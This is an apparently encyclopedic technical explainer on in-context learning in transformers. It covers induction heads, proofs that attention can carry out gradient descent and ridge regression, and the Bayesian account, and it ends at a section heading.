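# Does in-context learning show that transformers contain a general-purpose learning algorithm?

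## What in-context learning is and what would count as a general learner

In-context learning is improvement at a task from examples or other material in a model's input, without any change to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Suppose a prompt to a language model reads "cat → tac3, house → esuoh5, garden → nedrag6, lemon →". The invented rule is to spell the word backwards and append the number of its letters. A capable model continues with "nomel5", although nobody has stated the rule. The three complete pairs are in-context examples, each an input with its answer, and "lemon" is the query, the new input the model must answer. Because the weights don't change, the model keeps nothing it picked up from the pairs once the prompt is gone.

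Researchers disagree about how in-context learning works. According to *Illusion or Algorithm?*, some attribute it to memorised training data, while others think models develop a real algorithm just from training to predict the next piece of text.

### How a transformer processes a prompt

Most of the evidence concerns the transformer, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), sends the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. One such run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

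Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions in the text. From the vector at each position it computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (The query vector shares only its name with the query at the end of a prompt.) To update one position, the layer compares that position's query vector $q$ with the key vector $k_i$ of every position it may look at, which in a language model means itself and the earlier ones. It then adds up the value vectors $v_i$ in proportion to the match:

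$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and the fraction on the right is the softmax function, which ensures that the coefficients $a_i$ are positive and sum to one. Theorists often drop the softmax and use the plain products $q \cdot k_i$ as coefficients. This simplified version, called linear attention, is easier to analyse exactly.

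The coefficients $a_i$ let a network with fixed weights behave differently in different contexts. The weights determine how the layer computes $q$, $k$ and $v$, but the layer computes new $a_i$ for every prompt, so the function the network applies to "lemon" can change with the examples that precede it.

A layer usually runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side. The feed-forward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward layer each add their result to the vector already there, so later layers can build on what earlier ones computed. The number of layers is fixed, so any step-by-step procedure inside a single forward pass has to finish within them. GPT-3, the language model that made in-context learning famous, has 96 layers.

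Two attention heads are enough to implement a very small learning procedure called an induction head. In the sequence "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the vector at "sat" contains the information that "cat" preceded it. At the final "cat", a head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "sat" and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that the rule holds for any two tokens, so it also works on random sequences that no training text contained. Literal copying cannot complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", because the correct answer, "Cairo", is not in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) treats such tasks as a separate class for this reason.

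### Slow learning in the weights, fast learning in the context

Researchers used to adapt a language model to a new task usually by fine-tuning it. They collected thousands of labelled examples and adjusted the weights by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the weights unchanged and put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them. On the simple task of removing random symbols from a word, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and it rose more steeply in larger models. They also gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model wrote a sentence that used the word as defined, though with the slightly awkward past tense "screeghed".

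Brown and colleagues described this as meta-learning, or learning how to learn, with two loops. The outer loop is ordinary training, in which "slow outer-loop gradient descent" changes the weights over a huge body of text. The inner loop is fast and runs within the forward pass, where the model adapts to the current sequence through its intermediate vectors. Training on ordinary text can encourage the inner loop because a single document sometimes repeats the same small task, such as a column of sums or a list of translated phrases, and a network that catches the pattern early predicts the rest of the document better.

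The two loops can run different kinds of algorithms. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of work on how networks combine known parts into new wholes, notes that the inner loop can have its own update rule and its own built-in preferences among solutions. The fact that gradient descent produced the weights is not by itself a reason to expect it in the forward pass.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from scratch in the prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training, and they expected a spectrum between the two. Researchers now distinguish task recognition, in which the model uses the examples to identify a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it learns a new mapping from the examples. A model cannot learn to translate French from a few dozen sentence pairs, so that ability must come from pretraining, whereas unscrambling words or using nonsense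 words looked more like learning on the spot.

Where models fall on that spectrum matters for both capability and safety. If training on next-token prediction alone produced a general learner, one simple objective would have yielded an ability that extends far beyond the training data, and a user could teach the finished model an unfamiliar subject by putting the material in its context. If models mostly recognise tasks, their abilities end roughly where their training data ends, and developers have to extend them domain by domain. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, counts the inability of current models to keep learning among the biggest obstacles to general-purpose AI, and a strong enough inner learner would remove part of that obstacle. On safety, Olsson and colleagues warned that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour after a long context harder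 to anticipate, and that it would be an obvious way for a network to come to run its own optimisation process, one its developers did not design.

### What would count as a general learner

Calling something "learning" claims very little about it, so the question depends mostly on what "general" means. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which combines every use of context. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, likewise count any case where context lowers the error on later predictions in a non-trivial way, including following instructions and working out what a pronoun refers to. Sets of input-output pairs are one narrow kind. Their minimal case is a network that receives a piece of information and repeats it after a delay. They concede that this hardly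 seems to count as learning, though such a network can store and reproduce patterns it never met in training. De Wynter argued in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) that in-context learning does fit the mathematical definition of learning, and that describing it fully requires experiments.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, supplied a definition that one can test. They start from maps of the form

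$$\left(\{x_i, y_i\}_{i=1}^{N},\; x'\right) \mapsto y'$$

which take a set of $N$ examples and a query $x'$ and return an answer $y'$. Such a map is a learning algorithm if its answers improve as the set of examples grows. It is a general-purpose learning algorithm if it does this on a wide range of tasks, including tasks very unlike those it was built or trained on. Gradient descent on a suitable error measure is their standard example of a general-purpose algorithm that people designed. Crossing the two properties, learning from examples and working on new tasks, gives four cases.

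| | Works only on tasks from training, or close to them | Works on very different tasks too |
|---|---|---|
| **More examples do not help** | *Memorising tasks*: good answers at once on training tasks, poor ones elsewhere | *Generalising without examples*: good answers at once, even on a new task |
| **More examples help** | *Identifying tasks*: the examples narrow down which known task this is | *General learning*: answers improve with each example, on new tasks as well |

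The two cases in the bottom row are easy to confuse. A network that only identifies tasks also does better with ten examples than with one, because ten examples make it clearer which known task it has been given. Rising accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a general learner unless the tester can be sure the task was absent from training. Some transformers reach the bottom right cell. Kirsch and colleagues' transformers did so on tasks made from image datasets, after training on at least 8,192 tasks.

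The definition doesn't specify how wide a "wide range" has to be. Kirsch and colleagues asked for success across different image collections, such as handwritten digits, clothing and photographs of objects. That is a demanding test for a network trained only on digits, but every task still involves sorting images into a fixed set of classes. Requiring success on every possible task would be unreasonable. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) invokes the "no free lunch" principle, which implies that test tasks cannot be wholly unrelated to the training tasks if a model is to succeed on them. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and the informative measurement is how fast performance falls as tasks become less like the training data.

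*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, sets a stricter standard. Its examples of real learning are the human brain and AlphaZero, the program that mastered board games by playing against itself. Both keep building new knowledge on earlier new knowledge for a very long time, and both work out things that no example shows them. The essay's central argument is that a transformer with frozen weights has only its intermediate vectors to work with, and that these probably could not reproduce what another learning algorithm achieves by changing its own weights over millions of steps. In a thought experiment, a model is given a textbook for a wholly new science in its context. The essay predicts, without testing it, that the model could not understand and extend the field. It does allow that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight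 updates.

The definition from Kirsch and colleagues concerns breadth, the variety of tasks on which examples help, while the essay is mostly about depth, how far learning can build on itself. An algorithm can have breadth without much depth. For example, a procedure that fits a good classifier to any small dataset is general by their definition even if it never invents a concept.

### Training on example sets and training on text

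Kirsch and colleagues got their learner by meta-training, which means training a network on many small learning problems so that it learns how to learn from examples. The experimenter draws a task, draws examples from it, and lets the network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, predict each answer from the pairs before it. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the total error over all positions and tasks:

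$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim p(D)}\left[\sum_{j} \ell\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1}, x_j),\, y_j\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset for one task, $p(D)$ is the distribution of tasks, $D_{1:j-1}$ contains the pairs already shown, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. This objective directly rewards in-context learning, because a network that ignored the earlier pairs would do badly whenever the same input has different answers in different tasks.

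Pretrained language models, by contrast, are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, and in-context learning appeared without anyone setting it as the goal. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected to theories that treat these models and meta-trained ones as the same. The studies they criticised meta-trained networks on the same restricted family of tasks used in the test, such as linear regression. Those networks had also seen only sequences of pairs followed by a query, so they had already learned the test's format, which is rare in web pages and books. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) points to the same mismatch, observing that real prompts are often unstructured and may contain no labelled answers.

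One large advantage of meta-training as evidence is that the experimenter chose the training tasks and knows which test tasks are new. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) notes that the overlap between training and test data is often hard to measure when the text comes from the web. Brown and colleagues had this problem with GPT-3. A programming error left some known overlaps in the training data, and when they searched for shared runs of 13 words, they found that more than half the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks were potentially contaminated. Scores mostly changed very little when only the clean examples were counted, which suggests that memorised answers did not raise them much. This is weaker evidence that the model was not recognising tasks from training, because the same rule can appear there in completely different words.

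Generalisation is hard to explain even when researchers fully control the tasks. A network trained on a finite list of tasks does best on its training objective by treating every new context as one from the list, which is why *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) calls success on unseen tasks "rather paradoxical".

### Three questions that often run together

"Do transformers contain a learning algorithm?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether any setting of the weights makes a transformer's forward pass carry out a learning algorithm, such as gradient descent on the examples. The second is what training makes a transformer compute. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training won't necessarily find suitable weights just because they exist. The third is what pretrained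 language models compute when they are given examples in a prompt.

Shen and colleagues compared two easily confused hypotheses about in-context learning and gradient descent. Under the weaker hypothesis, for a given task there exist some weights with which a transformer's in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. Under the much stronger one, the equivalence holds for any weights that result from pretraining on unlabelled data, and for any well-defined task. A proof of the weaker hypothesis therefore doesn't establish the stronger one.

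Negative results carry over more reliably than positive ones. If no weights could make a transformer run a given procedure, no training method could produce a transformer that runs it, and no language model would contain it. A proof that such weights exist shows that a transformer can run the procedure, but experiments are still needed to test whether training produces such weights and whether language models contain the procedure.

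## Proofs that attention can carry out gradient descent and regression

Most proofs about what a forward pass can compute concern linear regression, which means fitting a straight line, or its equivalent with several inputs, to a set of points. Linear regression has known exact solutions, so a theorist can take a standard method and look for attention weights that carry it out.

### Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent

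Suppose each in-context example pairs an input $x_i$, a list of $d$ numbers, with an answer $y_i$, a single number. A linear model predicts $w \cdot x$, where $w$ holds one coefficient for each number in the input. These coefficients are fitted to the examples and are separate from the transformer's weights. When $d = 1$, $w$ is the slope of a line through the origin.

Least-squares regression picks the $w$ that minimises the squared error over the $N$ examples:

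$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the solution is a slope of 2, which fits both exactly. The general solution is $w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the answers. With one number per input, this reduces to $\sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$, which is 10/5 = 2 for these examples.

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the sum of squared errors, which changes the solution to $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$. With $\lambda = 1$, the slope in the example drops to 10/6 (about 1.67). This is worse here because the data have no noise, but when the answers contain random noise, the penalty keeps $w$ from fitting it.

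Gradient descent approaches the least-squares solution without inverting a matrix. It starts from a guess and repeats the step

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - w \cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each example moves $w$ along its own input, in proportion to the current error on that example.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found weights with which a single linear-attention layer makes exactly this step. If the starting guess is $w = 0$, the error on each example is simply $y_i$. One step then gives the coefficients on the left below, and these give the prediction on the right:

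$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad w_1 \cdot x_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

The expression on the right no longer contains $w$. It is a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted by the dot product of that example's input with the query. Linear attention computes $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$, which has the same form. So a linear attention layer can compute the sum by using the examples' inputs as keys, their answers as values and the query's input as its query vector.

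To arrange this, put each example into one token $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$ and the query into a token $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$, with a zero where the answer should go. The matrices are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I$$

$W_K$ and $W_Q$ keep the input and erase the answer. $W_V$ keeps only the answer and flips its sign. $P$ is the projection matrix that an attention layer applies to its output, and here it supplies the factor $\eta/N$. The layer adds the result to the query token, whose last entry changes from 0 to minus the prediction, and a final change of sign gives the prediction itself. (For a starting guess $w_0$ other than zero, $w_0^\top$ goes into the lower left of $W_V$, and the last entry of the query token starts at $-w_0 \cdot x_{\text{query}}$.)

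Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and the step size is 0.4. One step of gradient descent gives a slope of $w_1 = \frac{0.4}{2}(2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = 2$, so the prediction is 6. Attention produces the same prediction without computing the slope. The dot products of the inputs with the query are 3 and 6, the weighted sum of the answers is $2 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 6 = 30$, and multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6.

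The minus sign in $W_V$ allows the layers to stack. The layer updates the example tokens along with the query token, and on an example token the same operation subtracts $w_1 \cdot x_i$ from $y_i$, which leaves the error after the first step. A second layer with the same matrices therefore works on these errors, as a second gradient step requires.

With a step size of 0.1, the first layer corresponds to a slope of 0.5. It turns the example tokens into (1, 1.5) and (2, 3) and the last entry of the query token into −1.5. The second layer uses the remaining errors to add 0.375 to the slope, which brings it to 0.875 and the prediction to 2.625. Each extra layer removes a quarter of the remaining distance to the true slope of 2, so the slope after ten layers is about 1.89. In this construction the query attends to the examples but supplies no key or value, so each step uses only the errors on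 the examples.

The step size of 0.4 gave the right answer in one step only because it suited those inputs. If the examples are instead (2, 4) and (4, 8), which lie on the same line, one step of size 0.4 gives a slope of $\frac{0.4}{2}(4 \cdot 2 + 8 \cdot 4) = 8$, and the prediction for the query 3 is 24. A second step takes the slope to −16, even further from the correct slope of 2. The right step size for these inputs would be 0.1, but 0.4 is fixed in the layer's weights and does not change with the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that training can find the step size that works best on average over the training tasks. That step size will therefore suit inputs about as large as those in training.

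### Exact regression, and a choice of methods

Least squares doesn't have this weakness, since its formula divides by $\sum x_i^2$ and so takes the scale of the inputs from the examples themselves. The difficulty is that with several numbers per input the division becomes a matrix inverse, which attention cannot compute in one go. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, got around this by adding the examples one at a time. They used the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the new inverse when one example joins the matrix $A$:

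$$(A + xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x}$$

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) with $\lambda = 1$, the inverse starts at 1, falls to 1/2 after the first input and to 1/6 after the second. Multiplying it by $\sum x_i y_i = 10$ gives the ridge slope of 1.67.

The proof uses ordinary transformer layers, including the softmax and the feed-forward part. Akyürek and colleagues first showed that one layer can copy numbers between positions, multiply two small matrices held in a vector, divide by a number, or apply a fixed linear map. They combined these operations into a gradient step on a single example and a Sherman–Morrison update, each of which needs only a constant number of layers. The gradient step needs vectors of length proportional to $d$, while the exact Sherman–Morrison update needs length proportional to $d^2$ to hold a $d \times d$ matrix. More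 steps need proportionally more layers, so a model that processed a long prompt this way, one example at a time, would soon run out of layers.

The transformer constructed in *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids that problem by taking each gradient step on all the examples at once. It comes within an error $\varepsilon$ of the ridge prediction with a number of layers that grows only with $\kappa \log(1/\varepsilon)$, however many examples the prompt contains. Here $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the inputs are spread, and is near 1 when they vary equally in all directions and large when they hardly vary in some. Halving the permitted error requires about $1.4\kappa$ more layers.

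| Procedure | Layers | Vector length | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step on all examples | 1, with linear attention | $d + 1$ | von Oswald and colleagues |
| One gradient step on one example | constant | proportional to $d$ | Akyürek and colleagues |
| One example added to the ridge solution | constant | proportional to $d^2$ | Akyürek and colleagues |
| Ridge regression to within $\varepsilon$ | about $2\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | proportional to $d$ | Bai and colleagues |

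Bai and colleagues proved that a transformer can also perform a form of method selection using only the prompt. In one construction, the network divides the examples into two groups. It runs $K$ methods in parallel on the first group, measures their errors on the second, and outputs a blend of the predictions from the methods whose errors were lowest or close to it. Once the predictions of the $K$ methods are available, three layers are enough for the selection.

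They applied this to prompts whose answers contain an unknown amount of noise, drawn from $K$ possible levels. The best ridge penalty depends on the noise level, so no fixed penalty suits every prompt. The constructed transformer comes close to the lowest error any method could achieve on this mixture of tasks. The bound on its excess error shrinks slowly, like $(\log K / N)^{1/3}$ for $N$ examples, so halving it takes eight times as many examples.

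Another construction first checks whether the answers are all 0 or 1, which a single attention layer with six heads can do. If they are, the network runs logistic regression, the standard linear method for sorting inputs into two classes. If the answers vary continuously, it runs least squares.

These constructions use a modified attention that replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative products to zero, which Bai and colleagues describe as a technical convenience. A more important limit on generality is that the $K$ methods are in the weights from the start. The prompt can determine which method the network applies, but it cannot add a new one. If none of the $K$ methods suits a problem, the network outputs the prediction of the least bad one.

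### Which solution is best for one trained layer

Theorists set all these weights, but in 2023 Ahn and colleagues proved which weights minimise the training loss for a single layer of linear attention on random regression tasks, in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. Two other groups independently reached closely related results that year.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, studied a single linear-attention layer trained on inputs that vary equally in all directions, with noisy linear answers. They rewrote the training loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the coefficients the layer implies and the ridge regression solution. The layer cannot match the ridge solution exactly, because the solution contains a matrix inverse and the layer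 can only multiply and add. It minimizes the loss by taking one step of gradient descent from zero, which is the closest it can get, with a step size that depends on averages over the training tasks.

When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best solution is one step of preconditioned gradient descent. A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient, so that directions in which the inputs vary little get a larger step. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, showed that for noiseless linear tasks the trained layer predicts $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ with the coefficients

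$$w = \Gamma^{-1} g, \qquad \Gamma = \Lambda + \frac{\Lambda + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\,I}{N}$$

Here $g$ is the average of $y_i x_i$ over the examples in the test prompt, $N$ is the number of examples in each training prompt, and $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which measures how much they vary in each direction. When the training prompts are long, $\Gamma$ is almost the same as $\Lambda$. In the example with inputs 1 and 2, the mean squared input is 2.5, and $1/2.5$ is the step size of 0.4 that worked in one step. The layer's weights store the typical scale of the training inputs, whereas least squares would compute the scale from each prompt.

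Zhang and colleagues showed that the layer predicts well whatever the true coefficients are, even if they are far larger than those in training. If the answers aren't linear in the inputs, it comes close to the best linear fit, given long prompts in training and at test. But if the test inputs are $c$ times as large as the training inputs, the implied coefficients are $c^2$ times too large, just as doubling the inputs turned a slope of 2 into 8. Training a single layer on prompts whose inputs vary in scale does not fix this, because the layer still uses the same matrix for every scale. In one such case its average prediction tends to a third of the correct value. By Kirsch and colleagues' definition of a general-purpose learner, this layer is general across linear rules but not across input distributions.

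Mahankali and colleagues found a related limit when they varied how the training answers are generated. Even if random neural networks produce the answers, the best single layer still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression problem. Training on more complicated tasks doesn't lead it to a more complicated learning method, because the architecture can't implement one.

These results are more informative than the hand-made constructions because they concern which weights minimise the training loss. Zhang and colleagues also proved that training reaches the optimum from a suitable random start, in an idealised setting with unlimited tasks and infinitely small steps. The theory is weaker for deeper networks. According to Mahankali and colleagues' summary of the work by Ahn's group, $k$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent correspond to a critical point for $k$ layers, where the training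 gradient essentially vanishes. This does not establish that training reaches that point, or that no other weights do better.

### Next-token prediction and softmax attention

The proofs about trained layers assume meta-training on sets of labelled examples. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a setting closer to language modelling. (Mesa-optimisation is the idea that a trained network runs an optimisation process in its forward pass.) They trained one linear-attention layer to predict each next element of a sequence that follows a hidden rule $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$, with a new $W$ for each sequence. Each element is both the label for the one before it and the input for predicting the one after.

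Zheng and colleagues proved that training produces a model that takes one step of plain gradient descent on the least-squares problem of estimating $W$, if the first element of the sequence satisfies a symmetry condition. Independent coordinates with mean zero, such as draws from a normal distribution, satisfy it. When every sequence starts with a vector of ones, the condition fails and training does not produce plain gradient descent. They conjecture that it produces a preconditioned version instead, and their simulations support this.

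Even where the layer learns gradient descent, it can predict badly. With normally distributed starting elements, its prediction averages only one fifth of the true value, however long the context. The cause is again the fixed step size. Every coordinate in these sequences keeps the magnitude it had at the start, so each sequence needs its own step size. A step large enough for sequences with small coordinates would overshoot on those with large ones, so the step that minimises the average squared error is small. The layer can recover the rule exactly only with special starting elements, such as vectors with a single nonzero entry of fixed size. So a network can fail at its task even if it provably performs gradient descent in context.

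A more recent result removes the restriction to linear attention. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, studied classification, where each answer is +1 or −1 and the goal is a vector $\theta$ whose dot product with an input has the right sign. Write $z_i = y_i x_i$, and let the loss be the average of $\exp(-z_i \cdot \theta)$, which is large for examples on the wrong side. Dividing the gradient by the loss gives the step

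$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\sum_i a_i z_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(-z_i \cdot \theta)}{\sum_j \exp(-z_j \cdot \theta)}$$

The $a_i$ are softmax coefficients, so the algorithm needs the softmax that linear attention leaves out. They give the most weight to the examples that the current $\theta$ handles worst. An $L$-layer transformer can carry out $L$ such steps exactly. If some $\theta$ separates the two classes, the direction of the computed $\theta$ approaches that of the widest-margin separator as layers are added.

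Zhang and Cao also proved that training can produce a layer of this kind, which they then apply repeatedly. However, they trained the layer to reproduce the result of a gradient step. Learning to imitate a given algorithm is much easier than discovering one through training to predict answers, and this setup is even further from training to predict text.

### Rewriting the context as a change of weights

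The constructions so far need particular weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a statement that holds for practically any weights and any context. They consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the output of attention at the query when the context is absent, and $a + \delta$ the output when it is present. The feed-forward layer then receives $W(a + \delta)$ in place of $Wa$. The same result follows without the context if $W$ changes by

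$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

because $(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\delta$. The only requirement is that $a$ is not zero. With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose the weight is 3 and the context raises the layer's input from 2 to 4. The output is 12, and an input of 2 would give 12 as well if the weight were 6. The change $\Delta W$ is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, and it is the smallest change that does the job. For a network with several layers and the usual connections that add each layer's input to its output, Dherin and colleagues derive a similar formula with an additional vector. In a ten-layer transformer the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

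They also add the context tokens one by one and write the resulting changes in $W$ as a sequence of gradient steps. This identity is not by itself evidence that a transformer learns from its context, by gradient descent or otherwise, because it also holds for an untrained network with random weights, for a prompt of random characters, and when the context makes the prediction worse.

Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any sequence of changes to a matrix can be written as gradient steps if one chooses a suitable loss for each step afterward. Gradient descent usually starts with a loss that measures success at the task and derives the steps from it, whereas here the loss is derived from the steps. With linear attention, the loss can be the squared error on the examples, but this again relies on the special weights in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

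Another difference from ordinary learning is that $\Delta W$ depends on the query, so each new query has its own change of weights. In the regression example, a single slope of 2 works for every query, which is much of what it means to have learned the rule. To get something similar, Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed change of weights to as many as 100 queries. In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, this change also worked approximately on queries outside that set.

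The implied changes are evidence of learning only if they improve performance on the task. Dherin and colleagues found that they did, again in a transformer trained on regression. As the number of examples grew, the implied changes lowered the test error much as fine-tuning on those examples did, and the two kinds of change pointed in similar directions. This is an empirical finding about one trained network and, unlike the identity, could have turned out otherwise.

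### Is one gradient step more than a weighted sum?

An existence proof cannot show which algorithm a network uses. The same architecture can implement gradient descent, Sherman–Morrison updates or a procedure that chooses among several methods, so being able to implement gradient descent is no reason to think that a network uses it rather than one of the others.

The constructions also tend to assume a conveniently formatted input. Von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its answer into one token, whereas in ordinary text they are at different positions. This difference is fairly easy to handle, since they proved that an earlier attention layer can copy each answer into its input's token, an operation much like the first half of an induction head.

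A more basic objection is to the word "learning". After one gradient step from zero, a linear model predicts $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$, a sum of the answers weighted by how well each input matches the query. This closely resembles kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that averages the answers of similar examples. The formula has no step that compares a prediction with an answer or corrects a mistake. Attention computes weighted sums by design, so on this view, calling this one "learning" only makes the proof sound more significant than it is.

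The objection seems right for a single layer. It is much weaker for two or more layers, because the second layer works on the errors the first one left, and error correction distinguishes gradient descent from a similarity-weighted average. This correction produced the slope of 0.875 after two layers.

Adding a feed-forward layer also loosens the restriction to linear models. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that this layer can first turn each input $x$ into features $m(x)$, and that attention can then take gradient steps on a model that is linear in those features. Suppose the examples are (1, 1) and (2, 4), from the rule $y = x^2$. The best line through the origin has a slope of 1.8 and predicts 5.4 for the query 3. If the feature is $m(x) = x^2$, a linear model with coefficient 1 fits both examples and predicts 9.

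However, the features come from the transformer's weights and stay the same for every prompt. Such a network learns a new task quickly if the task is simple in terms of features it learned in training, but more examples will not supply a feature it lacks. Bai and colleagues did prove that a transformer can approximate gradient descent on a small two-layer neural network inside its forward pass, which lets the features adapt to the examples. Each step then takes two transformer layers instead of one, and the guarantee is much weaker because approximation errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In linear regression, they only add up.

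## The theory that in-context learning is Bayesian inference over tasks

The Bayesian account starts from the training data and treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about which task produced them. It defines the best possible answer to a query, regardless of how a network computes it. In constructions of gradient descent, researchers instead start from an algorithm and look for weights that carry it out.

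### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose each training document comes from one of several tasks. The prior $p(t)$ is the share of documents that come from task $t$. The likelihood $p(D \mid t)$ is the probability that task $t$ would produce the examples $D$ in the prompt. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each task once the examples are known:

$$p(t \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid t)\,p(t)}{\sum_{t'} p(D \mid t')\,p(t')}$$

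The Bayesian prediction for a query $x$ is the average of every task's prediction, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\;p(t \mid D)$$

For example, a model might label film reviews as positive or negative. The normal task has a prior of 0.9, and its labels are right nine times out of ten. The flipped task has a prior of 0.1, and its labels are wrong nine times out of ten. If every label in a prompt is wrong, each example is nine times more likely under the flipped task and multiplies the odds of that task by nine. The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 1 to 1 after one example, 9 to 1 after two, and 81 to 1 after three.

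| Flipped examples in the prompt | Probability of the flipped task | Probability of the answer "positive" for a glowing review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 3 | about 0.99 | about 0.11 |

A third task might label a review "positive" if it has an even number of words. If no training document follows this rule, its prior is zero, and so is its posterior, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior. Even a thousand examples that fit the rule would only shift probability between the normal and the flipped task, neither of which fits. But a task with a prior of one in a million would have a posterior above one half after seven examples, if each example is nine times as likely under it as under its rivals.

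### Why training favours the Bayesian prediction

If 900 of 1,000 training documents are normal and 100 are flipped, about 90 of each kind begin with a wrongly labelled review. A network that has read only that review cannot tell which of these 180 documents it is in. It gets the lowest loss by matching how they continue on average, which means giving the two tasks equal weight. After two wrong labels, about 9 normal and 81 flipped documents remain, so the best weight on the flipped task is 0.9. The proportions in the training data already follow Bayes' rule, so nobody has to build it into the network.

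Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, proved this for any prior. Let $p$ be the Bayesian prediction and $q$ the network's. The expected loss on the next answer splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ measures how far the network's prediction $q$ is from the Bayesian prediction $p$, and it is zero only when the two agree. So if the network can represent the Bayesian prediction, that prediction minimises the loss.

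The proof does not use attention, so it would also apply to other architectures. It describes an ideal endpoint that real training may not reach, and the loss does not constrain what a network does with contexts that the training distribution never produces.

### Documents with a hidden concept

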